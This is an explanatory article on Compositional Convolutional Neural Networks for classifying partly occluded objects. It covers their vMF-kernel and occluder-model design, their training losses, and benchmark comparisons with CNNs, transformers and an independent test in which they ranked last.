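# Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks and the recognition of partly hidden objects

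## Why do partly hidden objects defeat image classifiers, and what did Yuille and Kortylewski propose?

Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks, or CompositionalNets, are image classifiers built to recognise partly hidden objects. Adam Kortylewski, Alan Yuille and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published them in 2020. A CompositionalNet keeps most of a standard image-recognition network but replaces its last stage with a probabilistic model of an object's parts, where those parts usually lie, and what may be covering them.

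An object is partially occluded when something in front of it, called the occluder, hides part of it from the camera, as a fence does to a car parked behind it. Kortylewski's group sorts its test images by the share of the object that the occluder hides: none at level L0, 20–40% at L1, 40–60% at L2 and 60–80% at L3. At L3 the fence might leave only a headlight, a strip of door and half a wheel visible, but most people would still recognize a car.

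For most of the 2010s, the standard program for classifying images was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same learned filters at every position of an image. Its first stage, the backbone, turns the image into a feature map, a grid with one vector of numbers for each region. The region around the front wheel of a car gets one kind of vector, and a stretch of fence gets another. The second stage, the classification head, turns the feature map into a score for each class. In the widely used VGG-16 network, the head is "fully connected", so every number in the backbone's final feature map feeds into every score. The fence vectors therefore affect the score for "car" along with the wheel vectors, and the head has no separate step for excluding them.

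Occlusion would matter less if the network had trained on many images of partly hidden objects, such as cars behind fences. Kortylewski and Yuille usually test the harder case, in which the network trains only on fully visible objects. The occluded test images are then out-of-distribution, meaning they differ systematically from the training data.

### The argument from numbers

Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, the longer journal account of the model, that no finite training set of half-hidden cars can cover every case, because occluders vary in shape, appearance and position, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. For example, if a car is divided into 100 tiles and half of them are hidden, there are about 10<sup>29</sup> ways to choose which half. Most of those patterns never occur, since real fences hide connected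 strips, but the colour and texture of the fence multiply the count again.

The argument is part of a broader criticism of deep networks that Yuille had already made. In *Deep Nets*, an opinion essay, Yuille and Liu (2018) imagined a graphics program that renders a single object using 13 parameters, such as camera position, lighting and texture. With 1,000 values for each parameter, it can produce 10<sup>39</sup> images, while a person sees roughly 10<sup>9</sup> a year. Any dataset is therefore a tiny and probably biased sample of possible images, and Yuille and Liu attribute several failures to this. One detector's average precision on a sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 as the viewpoint changed. Pasting a guitar in front of a monkey in the jungle led a network to label the monkey a human and the guitar a bird, presumably because monkeys seldom carry guitars and jungles often contain birds.

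Yuille and Liu called the successes of deep networks immense, and they expected the networks to do very well in medical imaging, where context hardly varies (the pancreas is always next to the duodenum). But they argued that networks "in their current forms" were unlikely to handle the full variety of everyday scenes, and that part of the remedy would be compositionality, which means representing a thing explicitly as parts combined according to rules. A system that has learned the parts and rules from limited data can, in principle, handle arrangements that were not in that data.

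The counting argument alone would imply that CNNs also fail on whole objects. The 10<sup>39</sup> images in the graphics example show an object with nothing in front of it, yet CNNs classify such objects very well after training on a tiny fraction of the possible images. The argument therefore depends on a second premise in the essay, that a deep network is something like a dictionary of image templates, which can interpolate between patterns from training but cannot go far beyond them. Experiments are needed to test whether occluded objects fall outside that range.

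A small experiment by Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2019), reported in *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion*, supports the premise. They trained a VGG network on handwritten digits, some whole and some with a patch covering part of the right half. Accuracy was above 97% on test digits with patches on the right, but between 72% and 76% on digits with patches on the left, depending on what filled the patch. Much of the tolerance to occlusion that the network had learned did not carry over to the other side of the image.

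Designers can train a classifier on images with artificial occluders in every position and available texture. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, He and colleagues, 2020), the conference paper that introduced the model, tested such training with blanked-out squares and with pasted-in occluders. It found that the training helped VGG-16 but left its accuracy on heavily occluded objects well below its accuracy on whole ones.

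### People and networks on the same pictures

The case against CNNs relies on the claim that people are much better at recognising partly hidden objects. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) measured the difference in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*. Yuille was one of the researchers, so the study is not an independent check. They used 500 test images of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes, each with two to four unrelated objects, such as animals or furniture, pasted over the vehicle. In 77% of the images, these objects hid 60–80% of the vehicle. Twenty-five people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the images with a red box around the target. They had unlimited time and typed a name for the object without knowing that there were only five categories. The networks had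 trained on 4,049 images of whole vehicles and chose among the five categories.

On 500 images of partly hidden vehicles, people were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 50.0% for AlexNet, 54.0% for ResNet-18 and 62.6% for VGG-16. Without the occluders, the three networks scored 89.8%, 90.1% and 94.7% on the same images, so they had learned to recognize the vehicles.

The human figure is somewhat inflated. Zhu and colleagues discarded 5,359 of the 25,000 typed answers because they fitted none of the five categories or more than one. If every discarded answer counts as a mistake, human accuracy drops to about 73%, still ten points above VGG-16. That is surely too harsh, since the networks could only choose from the five categories.

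A more serious difficulty is that the people had spent their lives seeing partly hidden objects, while the networks had been fine-tuned only on whole vehicles. The study shows that the visible fragments contain enough information to identify the vehicle and that CNNs trained this way fail to use it. It cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training data.

The networks are also old. AlexNet dates from 2012 and the other two from the middle of that decade. Many newer vision models are transformers, which relate patches of an image to one another through a mechanism called attention. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) write, based on earlier studies, that people generally outperform vision models under heavy occlusion. In their own experiment, they laid coloured bars across objects and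 compared 165 people with CNNs and transformers. People did worst when the bars took their colour from the surrounding scene, and most transformers showed a similar pattern, but classical CNNs did worst with plain black bars. The people and the models had different tasks, so their accuracies cannot be compared directly. The difference in pattern between classical CNNs and most transformers is still reason enough not to generalise the 2019 scores to all neural networks.

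Zhu and colleagues also tried adding a memory network to AlexNet, meant to restore the features that an occluder had removed. Accuracy rose from 40.9% to 46.8% when the occluders were plain masks, but fell slightly, from 48.6% to 46.0%, when they were real objects pasted over the vehicles. One explanation they offer is that a blank mask mostly suppresses features, whereas a cat in front of a car also activates features for fur. A remedy therefore has to discount false evidence as well as cope with missing evidence.

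They also built a model that detects parts such as wheels and licence plates, which then vote for an object according to their positions. It reached 67.0%, but only 58.9% without the position information, so spatial layout evidently helped. Still, the full model was just 4.4 points better than VGG-16, even though it was trained with labels for 113 types of part.

### From shoe prints to cars

Kortylewski had met the same problem in forensics. *Model-based Image Analysis for Forensic Shoe Print Recognition* (Kortylewski, 2017), a doctoral thesis at the University of Basel, aimed to match prints from crime scenes to a gallery of reference prints. There was only one reference image per shoe, so learning from thousands of damaged examples was impossible. The thesis used a generative model, which describes how probable the observed image features are if a given shoe made the print. A discriminative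 model, such as an ordinary CNN, learns only what separates one class from another. The thesis extended an existing part-based model, which describes a shape as a set of small filters in an expected arrangement, each free to shift a little.

One shoeprint in the thesis shows the toe and heel but not the middle of the sole. The original model had to account for all its parts, including those in the empty middle, and the alignment with the best overall score was wrong. Kortylewski gave every part a switch that turns it off where a general background model accounts for the image better than the part does. A missing piece can then lower the score only by a limited amount. With the switches in place, the model aligned correctly with the toe and heel. The thesis credits earlier work on part models for the idea of the switch.

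This also gets around the combinatorial argument. Modelling every object that might cover a print is infeasible, so the thesis treats them all as clutter. The model only has to detect that a region looks more like clutter than like a particular part of a particular shoe, without identifying what covers it.

Shoe prints, though, are flat and hardly affected by lighting, while cars are seen from many angles, reflect light and come in many designs. The 2019 paper by Kortylewski and colleagues dealt with this by modelling the features of a trained CNN instead of the image, since those features already change little with lighting and small deformations. The method clusters the feature vectors from VGG-16 into a dictionary of 600 typical patterns, many of which correspond to recognisable object parts. For each position in a new image, it records whether each dictionary entry is present. Each class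 has four spatial templates, roughly one per range of viewpoints, which give the probability of every entry at every position. At each position, the method then uses either the template or a background model, whichever fits better, as in the thesis.

The resulting dictionary-based model served as a backup for VGG-16, which classified each image first. If VGG-16's confidence was 0.6 or lower, the dictionary-based model's answer replaced VGG-16's. The table gives accuracy in per cent on vehicles from PASCAL3D+, a collection of object photographs, with other objects pasted over parts of the vehicles. All the models were trained only on fully visible objects.

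| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, as trained for the 2019 paper | 98.6 | 87.9 | 66.3 | 42.7 |
| VGG-16, as trained for the 2020 paper | 99.2 | 93.8 | 79.6 | 62.2 |
| Dictionary-based model alone | 92.1 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 87.1 |
| VGG-16 (2019) with the dictionary-based model as backup | 98.3 | 94.4 | 91.4 | 87.2 |

The dictionary-based model loses only five points between whole objects and mostly hidden ones. When the group retrained VGG-16 for the 2020 paper, it scored almost 20 points higher at L3 than in the 2019 paper, and the dictionary-based model's lead shrank from 44 points to 25. Five people who took the same kind of test in 2019 scored 98.3% at L3.

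On whole objects, however, VGG-16 does better, scoring 99.2% against 92.1% for the dictionary-based model. Kortylewski and colleagues attribute this to how the models are trained. The dictionary-based model learns the typical features of each class, whether or not they help to tell a bus from a car, while a CNN is trained only to tell the classes apart. The yes-or-no coding also discards detail, and because it is not differentiable, training cannot use classification errors to adjust the features. The background model lowers accuracy slightly too, probably because the model sometimes mistakes an unusual part of a vehicle for clutter. Without it, the same templates scored 93.6% on whole objects.

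Using the dictionary-based model as a backup seemed to combine the strengths of both models, but the backup takes over only if VGG-16's confidence drops when something covers the object. On photographs with natural occlusion, it apparently often did not. In tests that Kortylewski and colleagues reported in 2020, the combination scored 69.9% at L3, while the dictionary-based model alone scored 76.7%. VGG-16 must have misclassified, with high confidence, some images that the backup would have classified correctly.

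In his lecture slides *Vision as Bayesian Inference*, Yuille describes the strategy that followed as bringing back generative models but building them on deep-network features, which are easier to model than pixels. The 2020 proposal was to do this inside one network. It keeps the backbone but replaces the fully connected head with a generative model of parts and occluders. The new head uses real-valued features instead of a yes-or-no code, so it is differentiable and can be trained together with the backbone. Every image goes through this head, whether or not the object is partly hidden.

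## How does a CompositionalNet classify an object it can only partly see?

A CompositionalNet scores each class by how probable the image's features would be if the image showed an object of that class, possibly with something in front of it. To recognize a car photographed from the side with a fence across its rear half, the network has to find evidence of parts in the photograph, compare those parts with the layout of a car, and keep the fence from counting against the car class.

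### From features to parts

The backbone first turns the photograph into a feature map. For an image 224 pixels high, VGG-16's pool4 layer gives 14 rows of positions, with a vector of 512 numbers at each position. The new head rescales every vector to length one, so only its direction matters.

It then compares each vector with a dictionary of vMF kernels. A kernel is also a direction, the centre of a cluster of feature vectors that often occur in the training images. "vMF" stands for von Mises-Fisher, a probability distribution that does for directions roughly what the bell curve does for ordinary numbers. The likelihood of a feature vector *f* under kernel *k* is

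p(f | k) = exp(σ μ<sub>k</sub> · f) / Z(σ)

Here μ<sub>k</sub> is the direction of the kernel, and μ<sub>k</sub> · f is the cosine of the angle between the kernel and the vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The number σ controls how sharply the likelihood falls as the angle grows, and Z(σ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Kortylewski and colleagues set σ to 30 for every kernel. If a vector has a cosine of 0.9 with a wheel kernel and 0.8 with a door kernel, it is e<sup>3</sup>, or about 20, times as likely under the wheel kernel. Z(σ) is hard to compute for vectors with this many components, but with a fixed σ it is the same for all kernels and cancels whenever they are compared.

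In *A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification*, Kaushik, Kortylewski and Yuille (2024) prefer this distribution to a Gaussian because the feature vectors and kernel centres all have length one, so they lie on a sphere.

The same kernels apply everywhere in the image, so a 1×1 convolution, a filter that covers one grid position at a time, can compute all the cosines. An exponential then converts them into likelihoods, one for every kernel at each position. Both operations are standard in neural networks, and training can pass error signals back through them.

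Nobody labels the kernels, but many of them match object parts. Kortylewski and colleagues found kernels for the tail fin of an aeroplane, the side of a school bus and the top of a bicycle wheel. They also used network dissection, which checks for overlap between a network's responses and image regions that people have labelled. The backbone's features matched some irrelevant parts, such as "pot" and "cap". The kernel responses did not, and more of them matched vehicle parts such as doors. The labels were coarse (one label covered the windowpanes of cars, aeroplanes and houses), so the match between kernels and parts is only approximate.

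*Localizing Occluders with Compositional Convolutional Networks* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compared these graded likelihoods with the yes-or-no code of the dictionary-based model. With graded likelihoods, mean accuracy on the vehicle test rose from 87.1% to 91.5% over whole and partly hidden vehicles, and from 92.1% to 95.9% on whole vehicles alone.

### Where the parts belong

A wheel near the bottom of the picture is good evidence for a car, while a wheel near the top is not. The model therefore has a set of coefficients α for each class and each position, one coefficient per kernel. They add up to one and describe which kernels to expect there. The likelihood of the feature vector at position *i*, if the object belongs to class *y*, is the weighted sum

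p(f<sub>i</sub> | y) = Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>i,k,y</sub> p(f<sub>i</sub> | k)

For a car seen from the side, wheel kernels have high coefficients at the lower left and lower right, and window kernels have high coefficients further up. All classes share the same dictionary, so a bus may use many of the same kernels as a car, with different coefficients.

As in the dictionary-based model, each class has four such templates for different viewpoints, called mixture components. The head scores all four and keeps the highest score. The components are learned by clustering, without viewpoint labels. When Kortylewski and colleagues compared them with the recorded viewpoints of the training images, they found that each component for cars, bicycles and buses was quite specific to one viewing direction.

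### How the fence stops counting against the car

If nothing is in front of the car, the model can multiply the likelihoods at all positions. But a single small likelihood can greatly reduce the product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature map has only four positions and the fence covers the fourth.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
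| Car | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.00336 |
| Bus | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0054 |
| Car, with occluder model | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0336 |
| Bus, with occluder model | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0054 |

In the first two rows, the car fits much better than the bus at three of the four positions, but the bus still scores higher overall. This is because the fence at the remaining position looks slightly more like part of a bus than part of a car, and that position outweighs the other three.

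The last two rows add an occluder model, which gives every feature vector a likelihood of 0.1. At each position, the head uses the larger of the object's likelihood and the occluder's (assuming for now that "visible" and "hidden" are equally probable beforehand). For the car, the occluder's likelihood is larger at position 4, and using it raises the product tenfold. For the bus, the object's likelihood is larger everywhere, so the product stays the same. The car has the larger product, so the head classifies the object as a car and marks position 4 as hidden.

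In practice the head works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For class *y* and template *m*, the score is

s(y, m) = Σ<sub>i</sub> max { log[(1 − π) p(f<sub>i</sub> | y, m)], log[π q(f<sub>i</sub>)] }

where π is the prior probability that a position is hidden and q(f<sub>i</sub>) is the occluder likelihood. The score for the class is the highest of its four template scores, and the class with the highest score is the answer. (The feed-forward formula that Kortylewski and colleagues print in their 2020 papers leaves out the logarithms and the priors, but this rule follows from the probability model they define.)

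The second term in the braces keeps the score at a position from falling below log[π q(f<sub>i</sub>)], however badly the fence there fits the car template. This minimum also depends on the prior, which the designers choose. In *Amodal Segmentation through Out-of-Task and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Sun, Kortylewski and Yuille (2020) describe the prior as a rough measure of how much occlusion they want the algorithm to handle. In the 2019 model, Kortylewski and colleagues used a prior of 0.7 for "visible" at every position. With that prior, the car in the example still scores higher than the bus, but by a factor of 2.7 instead of 6.2, because treating a position as hidden now lowers the score more. If the prior for "hidden" drops below about 14%, the bus scores higher again.

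The actual occluder likelihood comes from five occluder models rather than a constant like 0.1. Each model is a weighted sum over the same kernels that the object templates use, but its weights are the same everywhere in the image. Kortylewski and colleagues learned the models from natural photographs containing none of the target objects. Some fit plain patches best, others fit textured ones, and the head uses whichever fits best at each position.

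An occluder model has to fit an arbitrary bit of fence better than the car template does, but fit a wheel worse. If its likelihood in the example were 0.9 everywhere, it would fit better than both the car and bus models at all four positions, and the two classes would tie. Kortylewski and colleagues found that five occluder models gave a good balance between specific and general, and that using several gave slightly better results than using one.

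The comparison also yields an occlusion map, which gives the log of the ratio of occluder likelihood to object likelihood at each position. This value is positive where the occluder fits better. In the example it is about +2.3 at position 4 and −2.1 at position 1. The map depends on the winning class and template, so position 4 is hidden if the object is a car but would be visible if it were a bus. Kaushik and colleagues note that one could in theory add the "visible" and "hidden" explanations at each position instead of taking the larger one. In the example the car would still win, by a factor of 2.9, but the sum would not by itself show which positions are hidden.

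Among these papers, the most direct test of how much the occluder model contributes is on the 2019 dictionary-based model. With four templates per class, Kortylewski and colleagues measured a mean accuracy of 76.6% without the occluder model and 87.1% with it. Most of that gain came from images with artificial patches. When white boxes hid 60–80% of the vehicle, the occluder model raised accuracy from 26.1% to 70.2%, but when pasted objects hid the same amount, it raised accuracy only from 84.3% to 87.1%. So against pasted objects, which are closer to real occlusion, the templates accounted for most of the accuracy. The 2019 model also had a separate background model for each of the four types of occluder, which the 2020 model does not use.

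The same experiment suggests that the templates and the occluder model depend on each other. Going from one template per class to four raised mean accuracy from 84.2% to 87.1% with the occluder model, but did not help without it (77.3% with one template, 76.6% with four).

### Training on whole objects

Training requires class-labeled photographs of whole objects and some photographs that contain none of the target objects. It does not require images of partly hidden objects, and nobody has to mark where an occluder is.

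Training starts from a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Clustering the feature vectors from all the training images gives the initial kernels. A second round of clustering groups the images of each class by which kernels respond at which positions. Side views of cars, for example, tend to fall into one group and front views into another. Each group supplies the initial coefficients for one template. The occluder models come from the photographs without target objects and stay frozen afterwards.

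After this the group trains the kernels and templates by gradient descent, adjusting them in small steps to reduce a loss. In the journal account, the loss has three terms:

L = L<sub>class</sub> + γ<sub>1</sub> L<sub>vmf</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub> L<sub>mix</sub>

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The other two concern how well the model describes the features, whether or not the classification is right:

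L<sub>vmf</sub> = −Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>k</sub> log p(f<sub>i</sub> | k)

L<sub>mix</sub> = −Σ<sub>i</sub> (1 − z<sub>i</sub>) log Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>i,k,y</sub> p(f<sub>i</sub> | k)

L<sub>vmf</sub> moves the nearest kernel towards each feature vector. L<sub>mix</sub> adjusts the coefficients of the best-fitting template to make the observed features more probable under it. The variable z<sub>i</sub> is 1 at positions the head has marked as hidden, so those positions do not affect the template.

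Fitting a mixture model normally involves alternating between assigning each image to a component and re-estimating the components. In a CompositionalNet, the forward pass already identifies the winning template and the hidden positions, so each training step can use them directly. Kortylewski and colleagues set both γ<sub>1</sub> and γ<sub>2</sub> to 3 and trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the training images. They kept the backbone fixed because training it had no significant effect on the results. The loss in the earlier conference version has a fourth term, which penalises large backbone weights.

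The two likelihood terms matter a great deal for accuracy. Kortylewski and colleagues removed them one at a time from a CompositionalNet with a ResNeXt backbone, a more recent network than VGG-16. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The mean covers 13 conditions, one with fully visible vehicles and 12 that combine three levels of occlusion with four types of occluder.

| Training | Whole vehicles | L3, pasted objects | Mean |
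|---|---|---|---|
| Initial clustering only | 98.1 | 67.9 | 87.0 |
| Cross-entropy only | 99.5 | 58.3 | 84.4 |
| Cross-entropy and L<sub>mix</sub> | 99.6 | 77.6 | 90.1 |
| Cross-entropy and L<sub>vmf</sub> | 99.9 | 83.9 | 93.0 |
| All three terms | 99.7 | 83.3 | 94.1 |

All five rows have the same architecture, including kernels, templates and occluder models, but training with cross-entropy alone made the network worse than it was before any gradient descent. It improved on whole vehicles, the only kind it trained on, and lost almost ten points on vehicles mostly hidden by pasted objects. Its mean accuracy of 84.4% is only one point above that of an ordinary ResNeXt, so a head with components for parts and occluders is not enough by itself to make a network good at recognizing partly hidden objects.

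The likely reason is that cross-entropy depends only on differences between classes. Training can make a car template better at separating cars from buses while making it a worse description of cars. That does no harm on whole vehicles, but the occluder comparison needs p(f<sub>i</sub> | y) to be a sensible estimate of how well the features fit a car. Otherwise, the head cannot reliably choose between "car" and "fence". This might also explain why L<sub>vmf</sub> helps more than L<sub>mix</sub>, since the frozen occluder models are weights on the shared kernels and change meaning if the kernels drift.

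These results come from one backbone and one set of vehicles, so the small differences are weak evidence (at L3 with pasted objects, the full loss does slightly worse than the version without L<sub>mix</sub>). The gap of almost ten points in the mean is more convincing.

### Built-in assumptions

Given the class and template, the model treats all positions as independent, including whether each one is hidden. The score is therefore a sum over positions, so the model can decide separately whether each tile is hidden or visible. For a car cut into 100 tiles, it finds the best of the 2^100 possible patterns with 100 comparisons per template, and it doesn't need to have seen that pattern before.

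The assumption that positions are independent is also false. Yuan, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Instance Segmentation through Reasoning about Multi-Object Occlusion*, call it "very unnatural to treat every pixel independently", although it makes the computation fast. A fence or a hedge hides connected regions, but the score doesn't favour a connected strip of hidden positions over the same number of scattered ones. Neighbouring feature vectors also draw on overlapping patches of the image, so multiplying their likelihoods counts some evidence twice.

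Yuan and colleagues identify another simplification, the assumption that an image contains only one object, as the model's main limitation. The occluder models come from photographs without cars, so they are poorly suited to a car parked behind another car. The front car's doors and wheels may fit the template for the car behind it better than they fit any occluder model.

The number of viewpoints is also fixed in advance, at four per class. That seems adequate for road vehicles, which mostly turn about a vertical axis. Aeroplanes also bank and pitch, and Kortylewski and colleagues found that the four aeroplane components were much less specific to a viewpoint. They suggest choosing the number separately for each class, based on the training images.

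Finally, the object has to be in the middle of the frame. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets*, note that the training images are crops around the object, so every template describes where the parts lie relative to the centre of the crop. If the crop shifts far enough, a visible wheel lands where the template has a door, and the head may mark the wheel as hidden. Occlusion can cause such a shift, because a box drawn tightly around the visible front half of a car is centred on that half rather than on the whole car. Sun and colleagues therefore added to their later version a variable for the distance between the centre of the box and the centre of the object.

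## Does it recognise hidden objects better than standard networks?

On vehicles, CompositionalNets recognise partly hidden objects much better than standard CNNs when all the networks train only on whole objects. The lead nearly disappears if a strong CNN also trains on pictures with occluders pasted in. On an independent test with a more varied set of 23 classes, the CompositionalNet came last, even when nothing covered the object.

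### Vehicles behind pasted objects

Kortylewski and colleagues made their artificial test set by covering vehicles from PASCAL3D+ with white boxes, boxes of random noise, textured boxes, or objects cut out of other photographs.

In the conference paper, VGG-16 averaged 83.6% over the set's 13 conditions. The best CompositionalNet, a multi-layer model that combined a version built on VGG-16's pool4 layer with one built on the later pool5 layer, averaged 95.4%. TDAPNet, an earlier network for occluded objects that Kortylewski helped design, averaged 92.8%.

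The journal paper leaves out the multi-layer model and adds newer backbones. The table shows some of the paper's results as percentages. All the models were trained only on images of unobstructed vehicles.

| Model | Whole vehicles | L3, pasted objects | Mean of 13 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.2 | 62.2 | 83.6 |
| ResNeXt | 99.7 | 55.9 | 83.4 |
| Dictionary-based model | 92.1 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
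| TDAPNet | 99.3 | 79.8 | 92.8 |
| CompositionalNet, VGG-16 pool4 | 97.4 | 88.1 | 92.2 |
| CompositionalNet, VGG-16 pool5 | 99.3 | 72.8 | 93.0 |
| CompositionalNet, ResNeXt | 99.7 | 83.3 | 94.1 |

ResNeXt is a stronger network than VGG-16 on whole vehicles but did no better here on average, so a better backbone alone did not solve the problem. Giving ResNeXt the compositional head raised its mean by almost 11 points without any loss on whole vehicles. The lead over TDAPNet is less secure, because it was at most 0.2 points with a single VGG-16 layer. Most of the 2.6-point lead in the conference paper therefore came from combining two layers.

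The layer also matters a great deal under heavy occlusion. With pasted objects at L3, the pool4 version scored 15 points more than the pool5 version, and even the old dictionary-based model did better than the ResNeXt version. Kortylewski and colleagues also found that training and classification took two to three times as long with the new head as with an ordinary one, though they had not tried to optimise their code.

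### Vehicles behind real objects

A pasted-in cat has sharp edges and the wrong lighting, and a network might react to those rather than to the occlusion. The group therefore also collected photographs of vehicles with real objects in front of them from MS-COCO, a large set of everyday scenes. They estimated the level of occlusion by comparing each vehicle's visible area with the visible areas in the artificial set. This gave 2,036 test images at L0, 768 at L1, 306 at L2 and only 73 at L3.

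After training on whole COCO vehicles, VGG-16 correctly classified 63.0% of the 73 images at L3 (46 images), and the multi-layer CompositionalNet 86.3% (63 images). In the journal article, the single-layer VGG-16 versions both scored 82.2% (60 images), and the ResNeXt version got 67 images right. Gaps this large are hard to attribute to chance, even with so few images.

The claim that training on artificial occlusion cannot close the gap is much weaker. The group tried three such methods on ResNeXt. CutOut blanks out part of each training picture. CutMix joins patches from pictures of two different classes and mixes the labels accordingly. CutPaste, their own method, covers the training vehicles with the four types of occluder from the artificial test set. They also tried adding AutoAugment, a set of general-purpose image distortions. The table gives percentage accuracy on the COCO vehicles,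 with the last column converted into numbers of images.

| Model and training | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | Right at L3, of 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt, whole vehicles | 99.5 | 92.9 | 87.6 | 73.9 | 54 |
| ResNeXt, CutMix | 99.2 | 93.2 | 86.3 | 75.3 | 55 |
| ResNeXt, CutOut | 99.3 | 94.6 | 89.9 | 79.5 | 58 |
| ResNeXt, CutPaste | 99.6 | 94.5 | 93.1 | 89.0 | 65 |
| ResNeXt, AutoAugment and CutPaste | 99.3 | 95.3 | 93.2 | 90.4 | 66 |
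| CompositionalNet (ResNeXt), whole vehicles | 99.0 | 94.8 | 93.5 | 91.8 | 67 |
| CompositionalNet (ResNeXt), CutPaste | 99.0 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 91.8 | 67 |

When both were trained with CutPaste, ResNeXt scored 89.0% at L3 and its CompositionalNet version scored 91.8%, a difference of two images. Training ResNeXt with AutoAugment as well reduces the difference to one image. The journal article still reports a slightly higher average for the CompositionalNet, 94.8% against 94.6%, but that average gives the 73 images at L3 as much weight as the 2,036 at L0. Over all 3,183 images, ResNeXt with AutoAugment and CutPaste gets about eight more right than the CompositionalNet trained on whole vehicles, so the two are effectively tied.

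The conference paper's conclusion about augmentation was reasonable for VGG-16, which reached only 80.8% at L3 with CutPaste, but it did not hold for ResNeXt. After training on images occluded by boxes and pasted cut-outs, ResNeXt also handled real occluders that were not in its training data. This weakens the argument that no finite set of examples can prepare a network for the variety of occlusion. The CompositionalNet's remaining advantage is that it reached the same accuracy without any occluded training images, so its designers did not have to guess what might cover a vehicle.

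Such guesses affect accuracy. At L3, ResNeXt recognised one more image with CutMix and eleven more with CutPaste. More recently, King and colleagues found that an augmentation based on the occluder's colour made a ResNet more accurate than training with neutral-coloured occluders did, on both whole and partly hidden objects.

### From vehicles to a hundred classes

Kortylewski and colleagues also tested the model on classes from ImageNet, most of which are not vehicles, with COCO objects pasted over the test images. They compared a CompositionalNet that trained on about 49,000 unaltered images of 100 classes with a ResNeXt that trained with CutOut:

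| Model, 100 classes | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt with CutOut | 97.1 | 53.0 | 25.5 | 10.5 |
| CompositionalNet (ResNeXt, 1,024 kernels) | 94.2 | 56.1 | 32.6 | 16.0 |

The CompositionalNet does better at every level of occlusion and worse on whole objects. Its accuracy falls from 94.2% to 56.1% when an occluder hides only 20–40% of the object, so Kortylewski and colleagues were generous in concluding that it keeps its robustness at this scale. On vehicles, the same backbone and head scored 98.0% at the same level of occlusion with pasted objects. The number of classes explains part of the fall, but even with 25 classes, accuracy at this level was only about 70%.

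The comparison also used a weaker baseline than was available, a ResNeXt trained with CutOut. On the COCO vehicles, CutOut had helped ResNeXt much less than CutPaste, so the 5.5-point lead at L3 might disappear against a ResNeXt trained with CutPaste. The group acknowledged that their model particularly suits rigid objects such as vehicles, and expected that it would need changes to handle articulated ones such as animals.

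### Finding the fence, or ignoring it

To check how well a CompositionalNet locates the occluder, the group took images at occlusion level L2 that the network had classified correctly and compared its occlusion maps with the occluders' true outlines. They drew ROC curves, which plot the share of hidden positions the network finds against the share of visible positions it wrongly marks as hidden.

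All versions located occluders fairly well, and found boxes more easily than irregular objects. But the versions that located occluders best were not the ones that classified best. VGG-16 versions located occluders better than ResNet50 or ResNeXt versions, and for every backbone the earlier-layer version did better than the last-layer one. With pasted objects, the last-layer versions of all three backbones located occluders about equally well, yet classification accuracy on L3 images was over ten percentage points higher with ResNeXt than with the other two.

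Kortylewski and colleagues offer a conjecture to explain this. A network can become robust to occlusion by learning invariant features, which hardly change when something covers part of the object, or by finding the occluder and ignoring it. These strategies conflict, because if the features at a fence in front of a car still look like those of a car, the head cannot infer that the fence is there. ResNeXt has powerful features and relies more on invariance. VGG-16's features change more when something covers the car, which makes the occluder easier to find but the object's class harder to identify.

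If the conjecture is right, the ResNeXt version should do better with real occluders, because ResNeXt presumably learned its invariance from ImageNet photographs, where the occlusion is real. The VGG-16 versions should do better with pasted boxes and cut-outs, which are easier to locate. After training on whole PASCAL3D+ vehicles, the ResNeXt version did score higher at L3 with real occluders (87.7%) than with pasted objects (83.3%), and the pool4 version of VGG-16 scored lower with real occluders (76.7%) than with pasted objects (88.1%). Contrary to the prediction, however, the pool5 version scored higher with real occluders (78.1%) than with pasted objects (72.8%). The idea is plausible but poorly tested, because the real set has different photographs and only 73 images at this level.

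### An independent test

The results above all come from the people who designed the model. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, tested it independently at Duke University and the University of Missouri. Their benchmark, Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO), has 88,000 images of 23 classes, cropped from videos in which real objects cover one another. They fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet, using only whole objects, as Kortylewski's group had done. They tested the networks on about 26,000 images. The table gives accuracy in per cent; DeiT and Swin are transformers.

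| Model | Nothing hidden | Up to 50% hidden | Over 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | 66.7 | 50.8 | 32.1 |
| VGG-16 | 75.5 | 60.9 | 43.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1 | 66.5 | 49.6 |
| DeiT | 86.2 | 72.9 | 57.4 |
| Swin | 89.1 | 75.1 | 59.4 |

The CompositionalNet came last of 14 model configurations at every level of occlusion. It scored eleven points below VGG-16 on heavily hidden objects and nine points below it on fully visible ones.

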